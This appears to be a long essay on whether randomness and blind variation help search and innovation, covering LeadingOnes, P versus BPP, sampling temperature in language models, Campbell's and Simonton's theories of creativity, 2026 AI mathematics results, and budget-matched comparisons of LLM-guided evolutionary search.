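A commenter on MinibearRex's *Seq Rerun Worse Than Random* objects that some randomised algorithms provably beat every deterministic one. One example is LeadingOnes with a hidden order, where the task is to discover a secret string of n bits and a secret order of its positions. Each guess at the string is scored by the number of correct positions before the first mistake, checking positions in the secret order.

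If the string is 1011 and the order of positions is 3, 1, 4, 2, the guess 1110 scores 2, because it is right in positions 3 and 1 and wrong in position 4. The guess 1001 scores 0, although three of its bits are right, because it is wrong in position 3, which comes first.

*The Query Complexity of a Permutation-Based Variant of Mastermind* (Afshani, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) proved that the best deterministic method needs on the order of n log n trials in the worst case, and the best randomised method needs on the order of n log log n.

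The deterministic method starts with a string that scores 0, so the first position in the secret order must be wrong. It flips half the bits. If the score rises, the first position is in that half, and otherwise it is in the other half. With 1,024 positions, ten such trials identify the first one. The method then finds each later position in the same way.

To show that no deterministic method can do much better, Afshani and colleagues imagine an opponent who hasn't yet settled on a secret. The opponent gives each guess whichever score leaves more candidates for the first position, and reveals two positions only when two candidates are left. This forces about log n guesses for every two positions. The result also holds for a fixed secret, because a deterministic method's guesses follow from the scores, so some fixed secret would have produced the same scores. The argument fails against a method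 that makes random choices, because the opponent can't predict its guesses.

The randomised method first narrows the first position down to a small random set of candidates. Because the set is random, the second position is unlikely to be in it, so the method can start on the second before it has fully identified the first. Once it has several such sets, it flips a small random part of each in a single trial. The score shows the earliest position it hit, or that it hit none, and either result narrows the sets further.

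The table shows how the formulas compare for 65,536 bits, with logarithms to base 2 and constant factors ignored.

| Method | Order of growth | Value for 65,536 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Best method when the order is known | n/2 | 32,768 |
| Best randomised method | n log log n | 262,144 |
| Best deterministic method | n log n | 1,048,576 |
| Most standard evolutionary algorithms | n² | 4.3 billion |

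Randomness reduces the figure by a factor of four here, and constant factors could cancel that out at practical sizes. Standard evolutionary algorithms also make random choices, but they do far worse than the deterministic method because they make poor use of the scores. According to Doerr, the hard part of the problem is identifying the order, and knowing the order does save more than randomness does.

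The proven advantage of randomness is in the worst case. If every secret is equally likely, Yao's principle implies that some deterministic method also needs only on the order of n log log n trials on average. In practice, a pseudorandom generator with a fixed seed would probably be good enough, unless someone who knew the seed chose the secret.

### P and BPP

In LeadingOnes, a method learns about the problem only through scores. Computer scientists have also asked whether randomness helps when an algorithm can read the whole problem. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with at most a one-in-three chance of error on any input. Repeating the algorithm and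 taking a majority vote can make the chance of error arbitrarily small.

Every problem in P is also in BPP. Most complexity theorists conjecture that the two classes are equal, but nobody has proved it. In 1997, Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson showed that they are equal if certain problems are as hard as researchers generally believe. Their method uses a hard problem to build a pseudorandom generator whose output can replace the random draws. The generator's seed is so short that an algorithm can try every seed and take a majority vote of the results. Replacing random draws like this is called derandomisation.

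If P equals BPP, any yes-or-no problem that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error can also be solved in polynomial time by a deterministic one. But the deterministic version may still be much slower. For a 1,000-bit input and a 20-bit seed, it would run the algorithm about a million times, once for each possible seed, instead of once. Programmers still mostly test for prime numbers with fast randomised methods, which have existed since the 1970s, because they are faster than the deterministic polynomial-time test that Manindra Agrawal and two students found in 2002.

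Equality would not affect the LeadingOnes result, which is about the number of trials of a hidden function. Similarly, a self-modifying system often has to test a change to learn how it performs.

### Variety in language models

At a temperature of zero, a language model with no other source of randomness gives the same answer every time, so it either always or never solves a given problem, as Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) point out in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* At a positive temperature, repeated attempts can raise the chance of success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 succeeds is 63%. Researchers call this probability pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

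Variety is useful only because the system doesn't know which answer is best. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (2026) shows that, without other constraints, the distribution with the highest pass@k always produces the single best answer, so the paper has to impose a minimum amount of spread. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, partly because reasoning models can get stuck in repetitive loops at low temperatures. In *CarBoN* (2025), harder problems and larger numbers of attempts needed higher temperatures.

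Researchers disagree about how much a mixture of temperatures adds. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) gave a small Qwen3 model 30 competition mathematics problems. At one temperature, the model solved no more problems by valid reasoning with 13,312 attempts per problem than with 1,024. Spreading a similar number of attempts over temperatures from 0 to 1.2 raised the score by two problems, or 6.67 percentage points.

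In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the model solved a problem in 2 of 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and in none at 0.9. This is weak evidence that some problems need a particular temperature, because a model with a 2 in 1,024 chance of success per attempt at both temperatures would still fail all 1,024 attempts at 0.9 about 14% of the time.

Orly and colleagues tested four models on programming, mathematics and social-reasoning questions, typically with 1,500 attempts at each of at least 16 temperatures. The chance of solving a question nearly always had a single peak, either at zero or at a positive temperature. The best mixture of temperatures did about 10% better than any fixed temperature for at least some numbers of attempts. Most of this advantage disappeared when they chose one temperature to suit the number of attempts.

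Splitting the attempts between temperatures leaves fewer at the one that works best for each question, which explains this result. Suppose two questions have different best temperatures. An attempt at a question succeeds 1% of the time at its own best temperature, never at the other question's, and 0.6% of the time at a temperature in between. With 100 attempts per question, splitting them evenly between the two best temperatures gives a 39% chance of solving each question, while making them all at the temperature in between gives a 45% chance.

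A higher temperature also doesn't guarantee a new approach. *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (2026) observes that randomness in token choice tends to change the wording of an answer more than the reasoning behind it. In a translation experiment in *Ladders in Chaos* (2026), about 90% of second attempts were exact duplicates of the first when the model hadn't seen the first. Showing it the first attempt reduced the rate almost to zero, although duplicates became more common in later rounds. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that variety levelled off as the number of samples grew, but later when the model reasoned in many languages.

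More variety does not necessarily bring more success. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) tested a method for selecting sets of answers that differ in meaning. On school mathematics problems, the method increased variety but left pass@k about the same.

### Variety without random draws

A deterministic method can produce varied answers from a language model by tracking what it has already tried. *Priority Sampling of Large Language Models for Compilers* (Grubisic, Cummins and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that generates the first answer by always choosing the most probable token, and stores the alternatives it passes over. Each new answer branches off at the stored alternative with the highest probability, so no answer appears twice.

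They tested priority sampling on 50,000 programs against nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most probable tokens and ignores the rest. The task was to choose a sequence of compiler steps that makes the compiled program smaller than the compiler's own size-saving setting does. From 100 samples, nucleus sampling produced fewer than five different usable answers on average, while priority sampling produced 100. The table shows the average size reduction for the best answer found so far.

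| Method | 1 sample | 5 samples | 30 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random compiler steps | −12.56% | 1.60% | 2.36% | 2.76% |
| Nucleus sampling, temperature 1.2 | 1.80% | 4.05% | 4.61% | 4.80% |
| Nucleus sampling, temperature 1.4 | −1.19% | 3.99% | 4.63% | 4.86% |
| Priority sampling | 2.69% | 4.55% | 5.00% | 5.09% |

With 100 samples, using the model's knowledge instead of random steps improved results by about two percentage points, and replacing random sampling with deterministic search added another 0.23 points. Deterministic search mainly reduced the number of samples needed, since it did better with 30 than nucleus sampling did with 100.

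### Blind spots and parallel work

Priority sampling relies on the model's confidence, so it may miss a good answer to which the model assigns a low probability. Random sampling can produce such an answer on any draw. If the answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, it appears after 1,000 samples on average.

A deterministic method could match this in principle. At most 1,000 answers can have a probability of 1 in 1,000 or more, so a list of all answers from most to least probable would include this one among the first 1,000. But priority sampling doesn't produce this list, because it ranks its branches by the probability of a single token. Even finding the most probable answer is computationally intractable in general. This is the second of Yudkowsky's exceptions, where the better deterministic method requires too much computation.

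Random samples are also easy to produce in parallel, since each is drawn independently. Grubisic and colleagues describe their method as inherently sequential, because each answer depends on the alternatives stored from earlier answers.

*QuasiMoTTo* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the parallel work but reduces the duplication. The method divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible answer, with lengths equal to the answers' probabilities. Independent sampling picks k random points on the line. The simplest version of the method instead spaces k points evenly and shifts them all by the same random amount, wrapping round at the end.

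Suppose the sorting program's model chooses "merge" with a probability of 0.88 and "insertion" with a probability of 0.12. Eight independent samples have a 64% chance of including "insertion" at least once. Eight evenly spaced points, all moved by the same random shift, have a 96% chance, because they are 0.125 apart and 0.12/0.125 is 0.96. Each sample still follows the model's probabilities, and once the processors share the shift, each can work alone.

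On four sets of reasoning problems, this approach matched the pass@k of independent sampling with 25% to 47% fewer samples. It still uses one random number, but the gain comes from making the samples less independent of each other.

A search that uses no random numbers can also run in parallel if its candidates are easy to divide up. In the 20-bit needle problem, 100 machines drawing candidates at random need about 10,500 rounds on average. If each machine instead searches its own hundredth of the candidates, they need about 5,200. But if one machine breaks down, its share stays unsearched until another takes over, while the random search slows by only about 1%.

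## Whether innovation needs blind variation

In 1960, Donald Campbell argued that people can gain genuinely new knowledge only through blind variation, whether random or systematic, followed by selection.

### Campbell's argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anything that guides a search towards good candidates is knowledge that the searcher already has.
2. An innovation goes beyond what the searcher already knows.
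3. Existing knowledge therefore can't lead the searcher to the new part of an innovation, so the searcher has to find that part by blind trials.

Suppose the shop's sorting program is searching for a kind of sorting algorithm that nobody has described. The algorithm must not lose any orders, so the program can skip candidates that delete data. But if the program also had information identifying the fastest remaining candidate, there would be nothing left to discover.

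Campbell applied this reasoning to Logic Theorist, an early program that proved theorems of logic. One of its heuristics was to keep any change that made a formula more similar to the one it was trying to prove. *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020) quotes Campbell's comment that such selectivity represents "already achieved wisdom of a more general sort" and that it doesn't explain an innovative solution. The heuristic can also rule out good solutions, because some proofs require a formula to become less similar to the target at first.

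The essay responds to Bruce Neilson, who thinks Campbell counted a heuristic as blind if it might fail. According to the essay, Campbell meant that a heuristic narrows the options, and only the search among those that remain is blind. This reading fits Campbell's wording better, because he contrasts applying what is already known with "a blind generation of alternatives". It also makes his claim more informative. Almost any method can fail, so Neilson's reading would make nearly every search blind.

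### Where the guidance came from

Scientists don't choose their hypotheses at random. Stein and Lipton (1989) remark in *Where Guesses Come From* that if scientists did, it would be a miracle that astronomers usually produce conjectures about asteroids rather than unrelated subjects.

Campbell replied that people acquired their shortcuts through earlier trial and selection. Principia Cybernetica Web describes his idea of a vicarious selector, which is stored knowledge that eliminates a bad candidate before it fails in the outside world. For example, a programmer who has seen many programs crash can recognise some faulty code without running it.

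Stein and Lipton add that a search can look more guided than it was because its failures are hidden. A scientist may have forgotten her rejected ideas, considered them unconsciously, or made a lucky guess and justified it later. They compare this to a swindle described by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A con man tells half the gamblers on a mailing list that a team will win and the other half that it will lose. The next week, he writes only to those who received the correct prediction, and divides them in half again. If he starts with 1,024 gamblers, 32 of them will have received five correct predictions after five weeks.

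Nobody could have guessed a detailed theory such as Kepler's laws of planetary motion in one go, so hidden failures can't be the whole explanation. Stein and Lipton therefore accept that heuristics guide much of scientific thought, and compare them to biological preadaptations. Half a wing is useless for flying, but it may have helped an animal trap insects, and later mutations could build on it. Likewise, a heuristic that helped solve one problem can be a starting point for another. Some heuristics may be innate, but Stein and Lipton argue that most came from earlier blind variation.

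This reply explains how a search could be informed today even if all knowledge began with blind trials, but it doesn't show that today's search is blind. If earlier programmers needed 10,000 trials to discover a rule that now finds a good edit in five, a program that uses the rule needs only five trials.

The historical claim is also hard to test. Principia Cybernetica Web postulates that every case of foresight must have an explanation of this kind. If a critic points to a successful piece of reasoning, a defender can always reply that it depends on something people learned earlier by trial and error. That may be true, but it makes the claim compatible with almost any evidence about how people or programs innovate now.

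### Deduction and partial knowledge

The premise that guidance is knowledge already held is nearly a definition, but it leaves unclear whether that knowledge includes everything it implies. Someone who knows algebra has everything needed to solve x² + 4x + 5 = 0, yet may not know the solutions. The quadratic formula gives both of them, −2 + i and −2 − i, where i is the square root of −1, without any trials.

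One response is that applying a formula isn't innovation. Simonton uses this equation as an example of expertise without creativity, since the solver knows beforehand that the formula will work. But "innovation" then means a result that no reliable method known to the searcher would produce, so Campbell's conclusion is almost true by definition. Campbell's argument doesn't establish how many useful new results reliable methods can produce.

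Finding a proof is usually harder than applying a formula, because the rules of logic guarantee that each step is valid but not that it leads towards the theorem. Suppose a proof takes six steps, there are ten valid moves at each step, and only one sequence works. Searching all million sequences takes about 500,000 trials on average. If a heuristic narrows the choice to two moves per step and always keeps the correct one, only 64 sequences remain, and the search takes about 32 trials on average. Picking one sequence from a million takes about 20 bits of information, and picking one from 64 takes 6, so the heuristic supplies about 14 bits and the trials supply the other 6. If the heuristic rules out any of the six correct moves, all 64 sequences fail.

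Analogies also supply part of the answer. In an example from Stein and Lipton, a chemist trying to explain how a compound behaves starts with explanations that worked for similar compounds. This improves her chances of finding the right one, but the compounds may differ in the respect that matters.

Blindness therefore comes in degrees. Simonton's example is James Watson's work on the structure of DNA. Watson used models to find out how the four bases paired up, knowing that one of four possible combinations had to fit. Each had about a one in four chance of being right, so he had narrowed down the answer but still had to try the combinations to find it. On this view, Campbell's conclusion holds for whatever uncertainty remains, however large or small.

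### The fluctuation test

Biologists call a mutation blind if it is no more likely to occur when it would help the organism. In 1943, Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested whether mutations are blind, using *E. coli* bacteria and a virus that kills them. A few bacteria are resistant to the virus and survive. *Isolating Escherichia coli strains for recombinant protein production* describes two hypotheses about the source of this resistance. Either bacteria changed in response to their environment, or mutations occurred all the time and the virus merely selected the resistant bacteria.

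Luria and Delbrück grew many separate cultures, spread bacteria from each on a plate containing the virus, and counted the colonies that survived. They also plated several samples from a single culture in the same way. The two hypotheses could predict the same average number of survivors, but they predicted different variances, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

Suppose each culture grows from one cell to 1,024 cells in ten doublings. If contact with the virus gives each cell about a 1% chance of becoming resistant, a culture would have about ten resistant cells on average. The cells become resistant independently, so the variance is also about ten, and most cultures would have between four and 16 resistant cells.

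Now suppose that resistance comes from mutations during growth, and that each new cell has a 1 in 1,024 chance of mutating. A mutation in the first generation is very unlikely, because there are only two cells, but it leaves 512 resistant descendants. In the last generation, there are 1,024 chances of a mutation, each of which produces only one resistant cell. Each generation contributes an average of one resistant cell to the final count, so the mean is again about ten. The variance is the sum of each generation's expected number of mutations multiplied by the square of the number of descendants:

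512 + 256 + 128 + … + 2 + 1 = 1,023

| Source of resistance | Mean | Variance between cultures |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with the virus | 10 | About 10 |
| Mutations during growth | 10 | About 1,023 |

If mutations arise during growth, most cultures should have few resistant cells, and an occasional culture should have hundreds. Samples from a single culture shouldn't show this pattern whether or not mutations arise during growth, because they share the same history. Their differences therefore show how much variation comes from sampling alone.

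Luria and Delbrück found that the number of resistant bacteria varied far more between separate cultures than between samples from one culture. Most of the resistance mutations must therefore have arisen before the bacteria were exposed to the virus, so the virus could not have caused them.

The result applies to one kind of resistance in one strain. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *The Luria-Delbrück Fluctuation Test*, note that the results might have been harder to interpret with a different strain, because biologists have since discovered other ways that bacteria resist viruses. For instance, some bacteria have a defence system called CRISPR-Cas, which can store pieces of a virus's DNA and use them to recognise the virus later. *A Frameshift Mutation in wcaJ Associated with Phage Resistance in Klebsiella pneumoniae* gives this as an example of immunity that the environment brings about.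 A bacterium that acquires resistance this way makes a heritable change in response to a threat, so even in biology some useful variation isn't blind.

A similar test could show whether a program's edits are blind to a particular fact. The shop could have its program propose 1,000 edits when given the fact that orders arrive almost in sequence, and another 1,000 without it. If two edits in each set make the program faster, the proposals are blind to that fact. If 200 edits help in the first set and two in the second, the proposals are informed by it. Even then, the program may be unable to predict which 200 of the 1,000 will help, so the same search can be informed about the general direction and blind about the final choice.

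### Simonton's measure

Simonton's formula for sightedness, s = p × u × v, turns this mixture into a number. He uses the same initial probability (p), final utility (u) and prior knowledge of that utility (v) to define creativity:

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

An idea is creative, on this definition, if it is original, useful and surprising. Suppose the sorting program generates the idea of putting the orders into one pile per day, without comparing them with each other. The idea's initial probability p is 0.1 and its utility u turns out to be 0.9, but there was little prior evidence of that utility, so v is 0.2. The idea's sightedness is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018, and its creativity is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648. After tests establish the method's utility, the program selects it every time, so p and v both rise to 1. Sightedness is then 0.9 and creativity is zero. Simonton regards this change from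 discovery to expertise as the normal result of creative work.

Simonton (2013) already argued in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* that creativity is inversely related to sightedness. At the time he defined blindness as 1 − s, but he now uses 1 − v, which depends only on prior knowledge. The change matters for ideas that people reject because they already know the ideas are bad. For example, the sorting program would never try deleting half the orders to save time. This idea has p = 0, u = 0 and v = 1, so its sightedness is zero and the old definition would make it completely blind. The new definition gives it a blindness of zero, which makes more sense because the idea is already known to be useless.

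Simonton's argument depends heavily on his definition of creativity. His formula for c contains the factor 1 − v, so a fully creative idea has to be fully blind. Simonton acknowledges that this can make the theory look like a tautology. He defends requiring surprise by pointing out that the US Patent Office requires inventions to be nonobvious, and that without v there would be no way to distinguish an expert's answer from a lucky guess.

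This is a reasonable definition of creativity, but an engineer may care only whether a change is new and useful. Tsao, Ting and Johnson (2019) separate an idea's utility from what people learn from it. They measure learning by how much people revise their expectations of the idea's utility after seeing how it performs. A modification that works exactly as predicted has no surprise value, but it can still make a program faster. Simonton's formula shows that surprising improvements involve blindness, not that all improvements do.

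The theory predicts that if people don't know in advance which ideas will succeed, they will produce many that fail, their later ideas won't be consistently better than their earlier ones, and they will sometimes return to an idea they had put aside. Simonton finds surplus ideas and backtracking in Pablo Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*. He admits that individual cases can't confirm the theory, and that a large, representative sample of well-documented creative work would be a better test. If highly creative people usually got their best ideas at the first attempt, he would give up the theory as a general account of exceptional creativity.

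### The critics

The psychologist Robert Sternberg objected that creative people direct their thinking towards their goals, and that a theory modelled on evolution leaves out intention. He also compared belief in the theory to "conventional religious faith". Simonton answered that intention and blindness are compatible. Thomas Edison knew he wanted a durable filament for his electric lamp, but he had to test many materials to find one, which took unusual determination.

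Edison's case shows that wanting a result is different from knowing how to get it, but not how much Edison knew about the materials before he tested them. Sternberg could be right that creative people's ideas are usually well directed, and only evidence of what they knew beforehand would settle this. Simonton complains that his opponents rarely define "directed", which makes such evidence hard to gather.

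Subrata Dasgupta rejected the claim that creativity is a Darwinian process. Simonton now concedes much of this objection. He had introduced the Darwinian label himself, whereas Campbell's 1960 article didn't mention Darwin. Alexander Bain had published a trial-and-error theory of invention in 1855, four years before *On the Origin of Species*. Simonton therefore bases the theory on the limits of knowledge instead of an analogy with biology. Without that analogy, evidence that mutations are blind, such as the fluctuation test, provides no direct support for a theory of human thought.

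Liane Gabora (2013) objects that sketches an artist makes one after another can't be treated as a generation from which the artist selects. In biological evolution, the members of a generation compete under the same conditions, but an artist's first sketch may change what the artist wants from the second. Likewise, when the shop's owner sees that a routine shuffles same-day orders and adds a rule against it, the standard changes for every later routine.

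Simonton's theory allows people to generate and test ideas one at a time, so it doesn't require a biological generation. He also measures utility once the product is finished, which gives all the ideas a common standard. But this standard misses part of what a discarded sketch contributes, because a sketch with a final utility of zero may still have led the artist to a better goal. Gabora's objection therefore counts against a simple picture of selection by fixed criteria, even if the artist was blind to how each sketch would turn out.

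The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner treats blindness as all or nothing, so variation guided even partly by prior knowledge isn't blind. Simonton replies with an idea that has an initial probability of 0.5, a utility of 1, and prior knowledge of that utility of 0.5. Its creativity and sightedness are both 0.25, so the idea is partly guided and partly blind. If Kronfeldner's usage is right, most human innovation is a counterexample to Campbell. On Simonton's usage, human innovation supports a weaker claim that few of the theory's critics would deny, which is that innovators are usually uncertain which of their ideas will work.

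### Mathematics from language models in 2026

In mathematics, a system can prove something new by deduction alone, and a computer can check the proof. Recent mathematical results from language models are therefore relevant to whether innovation needs an explicit evolutionary loop.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, published *FrontierMath Erdős* in 2026. It is a set of 68 conjectures connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose conjectures whose solutions would be worth publishing in a leading journal. An AI system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

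In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five AI systems on 68 conjectures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 in total, including those solved outside Epoch AI's tests. The tested models couldn't have memorised the solutions, because their training data ended in June at the latest, before anyone had solved the conjectures.

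Such precautions are necessary. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that an earlier model, GPT-5, had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found published solutions that Bloom didn't know about.

Many of the 17 solutions came from the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an unreleased language model produced them after receiving about 4,000 problems. OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure,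 which used about as much computation per result as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro.

Mathematicians have not yet checked most of this work. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error, and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Infobae reports that outside experts found the error, but according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said an internal audit found it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

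A Lean proof shows that its conclusion follows from the formal definitions and assumptions. In a report on ten earlier results from GPT-6 Astra, SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. For FrontierMath Erdős, people settled the statements before the systems attempted the problems. Bloom reviewed those that Epoch AI had machine-translated into Lean.

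### Trial and selection without an evolutionary loop

These results count against the claim that innovation needs an explicit evolutionary loop. Epoch AI's agent can write and run code, delegate work to other agents and store notes. The published description mentions no population of proofs, no recombination and no rule for choosing parents, whereas AlphaEvolve selects parents from a database of programs. Two solved conjectures are a small sample, but one genuine case is enough to refute the claim that such a loop is always necessary. OpenAI's larger set of results is weaker evidence, because the company hasn't described how its fixed procedure works internally.

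The results don't settle Campbell's claim, because trial and selection can happen without such a loop. Epoch AI's agent has access to Lean, so it can write a proof, find that a step fails and try another. Software usually samples the model's tokens at random, and a long chain of reasoning may contain several abandoned approaches.

Training also involves selection. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely. The model's knowledge of mathematics comes largely from texts by people who made discoveries partly by trial and error. But learning to predict text is not blind, because it follows a gradient that already points towards fewer errors. Calling this blind variation would stretch the term to cover almost any way of learning.

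It can also be hard to tell what guidance a system had. In September 2026, OpenAI published a claimed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians working on the problem accused the company of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denied. If a system gets the crucial idea from someone else, its success is weak evidence of whether it could have found that idea without blind trials.

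Simonton's predictions suggest a more direct test. Researchers could count how many approaches a model abandons before it finds a proof, and check whether its later approaches are consistently better than its earlier ones. Many failed approaches with no consistent improvement would support Campbell, while it would count against him if the model reached most proofs directly. Epoch AI links to full transcripts of some successful attempts, including the model's reasoning and the code it ran. OpenAI has released only abridged summaries of the reasoning behind ten families of results, and these may omit the failed approaches.

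## What experiments find when methods get the same budget

Comparisons between search methods often mix two questions. One is whether a language model's knowledge leads to better results than blind mutation. The other is whether an evolutionary loop gives better results than independent samples from the same model. AlphaEvolve uses both a model and a loop, so its successes alone answer neither question.

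The answers also depend on how researchers measure the budget. The Darwin Gödel Machine's ablations held the number of iterations constant but not the cost. Researchers can instead fix the number of tests, the number of tokens or the money spent, and a method that wins on one measure may lose on another. The systems in the experiments below mostly improve other programs rather than themselves, but they draw on the same sources of candidates.

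### Quantum error-correcting codes

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are prone to errors. A quantum error-correcting code spreads the contents of k qubits over a larger number, n, so that the computer can detect and correct errors. The code's distance, d, is the smallest number of faulty qubits that can corrupt the contents without detection. A code with distance 12 can correct errors on any five qubits, while a code with distance 2 can detect an error on one qubit but can't correct it.

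Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, searched a family of codes, each defined by two short polynomials. One of the code sizes they searched allows about 900 billion pairs. Their system evolved Python programs that generate these pairs, with language models proposing the edits.

The researchers compared the models with random search and two genetic algorithms to find out what the models contributed. One genetic algorithm mutated the polynomials directly, and the other mutated the same kind of Python program that the models edited, for instance by changing a number or copying a block of code. Each method's score was the sum of the highest k it found at each of eight sizes.

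| Method | Evaluations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 80,000 | 299 |
| Genetic algorithm on polynomials | 80,000 | 703 |
| Genetic algorithm on programs | 14,000 | 1,037 |
| Language model, first run | 213,000 | 704 |
| Language models, second run | 16,000 | 464 |
| Language models, third run | 50,000 | 704 |

On this measure, blind mutation of programs scored 47% higher than the best language-model runs and more than twice as high as the second run, which had the most similar budget.

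But all the codes behind the score of 1,037 had a distance of 2 or less, so they were useless for correcting errors. The highest possible score is 1,080, because k can be at most half of n in this family. The genetic algorithm came within 4% of that by finding codes that store a lot of information with almost no protection against errors.

A common measure of overall quality is kd²/n. The best-known code of this type has n = 144, k = 12 and d = 12, which gives a quality of 12. The language models found a new code with n = 288, k = 16 and d = 12, which gives a quality of 8. They also found one with a quality of 12, but it was two copies of the known code side by side. Neither genetic algorithm found a code with a quality above 4.

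Cruz-Benito and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this result. The budgets were very different, and the genetic algorithm that mutated programs received no information about distance. The models' score included estimates of distance, though these were up to 12 times too high. The models' better codes could therefore reflect better feedback as well as better knowledge. A fair test would give the genetic algorithm a score that included distance.

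The models also increased k at the expense of distance. The largest gain in the first run came when the model switched to polynomials that each use only one variable. This raised k, but every code of that kind in the final catalogue had a distance of 2 or 4.

### How much should the model plan?

Neural architecture search looks for a good arrangement of a neural network's layers and other parts. In *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026) varied how much of this search a language model controlled. Their system represents a network as a tree of modules. At each step, it changes the tree, for example by inserting or replacing a module, then trains the new network and measures its accuracy.

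In the main ablations, each version of the system tried 100 networks. The starting network classified 24.21% of images correctly after one pass through the training data.

| How the system chose changes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model wrote new network code | 28.62% |
| The model planned each change to the tree | 33.45% |
| Software chose the general direction, with prompts that followed or opposed the model's usual preferences | 34.00% |
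| Software also used prompts that left the model few decisions | 36.18% |
| Software also repeated successful types of change | 38.86% |
| Software also learned which types of change tended to succeed | 40.78% |

Reducing the model's role in planning slowed the early gains but led to larger improvements later. When the model did the planning, it kept returning to familiar designs, and progress levelled off.

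A narrower experiment allowed only swapping one module for another. The best network was 29.98% accurate when the model chose which module to remove and picked the replacement from eight random options, and 35.58% accurate when both choices were random. The model set the new module's parameters in both cases.

This is evidence that random choices can beat a model's choices, but the random choices drew on human knowledge. The replacements came from about 1,400 modules that the researchers had extracted from published software, and choosing at random among proven parts is very different from editing code at random. When the researchers restricted the full system to basic modules and those of the starting network, its accuracy fell from 40.78% to 33.21%.

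The results are also noisy. Changing how often the system ignored its record of past successes moved the best accuracy from 34.72% to 40.78%, so gaps of one or two points in the table could be due to chance. The language models were small (4 to 32 billion parameters), although the largest did no better than the smallest.

Yoshimura and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with 100 passes through the training data. The version in which the model writes code reached 74.96%, and the version that changes the tree with less planning by the model reached 81.00%. The two versions also represent networks differently, so planning may explain only part of the gap.

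### ShinkaEvolve

Testing whether an evolutionary loop adds anything to a model's own samples requires a different comparison, in which both sides use a language model. Several researchers have used ShinkaEvolve for this. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) introduced the system as an open-source alternative to AlphaEvolve that needs fewer trials.

Like AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve keeps several populations of programs. One of its rules for choosing a parent ranks the programs by score and gives the program of rank r a probability proportional to 1/r^α. With three programs and an α of 1, the probabilities are 55%, 27% and 18%. A larger α concentrates the search on the best program, and an α of zero gives every program the same chance.

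Three other features are meant to avoid wasted trials:

- Before testing a new program, the system compares it with earlier ones. If it is very similar to one of them, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful.
- The system records which of its language models produce the largest improvements, and uses those models more often.
- Every few generations, a language model summarises what has worked and adds advice to later prompts.

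Lange and colleagues first tested ShinkaEvolve on packing 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of the circles' radii is as large as possible. It beat AlphaEvolve's result after trying 150 programs, whereas they say existing systems typically need thousands.

### Two simple baselines

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. The first keeps the best of many independent samples. In the second, sequential conditioned sampling, the model generates a batch of programs, receives a random selection of those that ran without errors, and generates another batch. This method uses the scores only at the end, to pick the best program.

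The comparison covered nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, ten programming contests on hard optimisation problems, and ten machine-learning competitions. Each method had a budget of $20 per mathematical problem. For the machine-learning competitions, AIDE, an evolutionary system designed for such competitions, replaced ShinkaEvolve. The table shows how often each simple method matched or beat the evolutionary one.

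| Tasks | Budget per task | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems | $20 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Optimisation contests | 50 programs | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 24 hours | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

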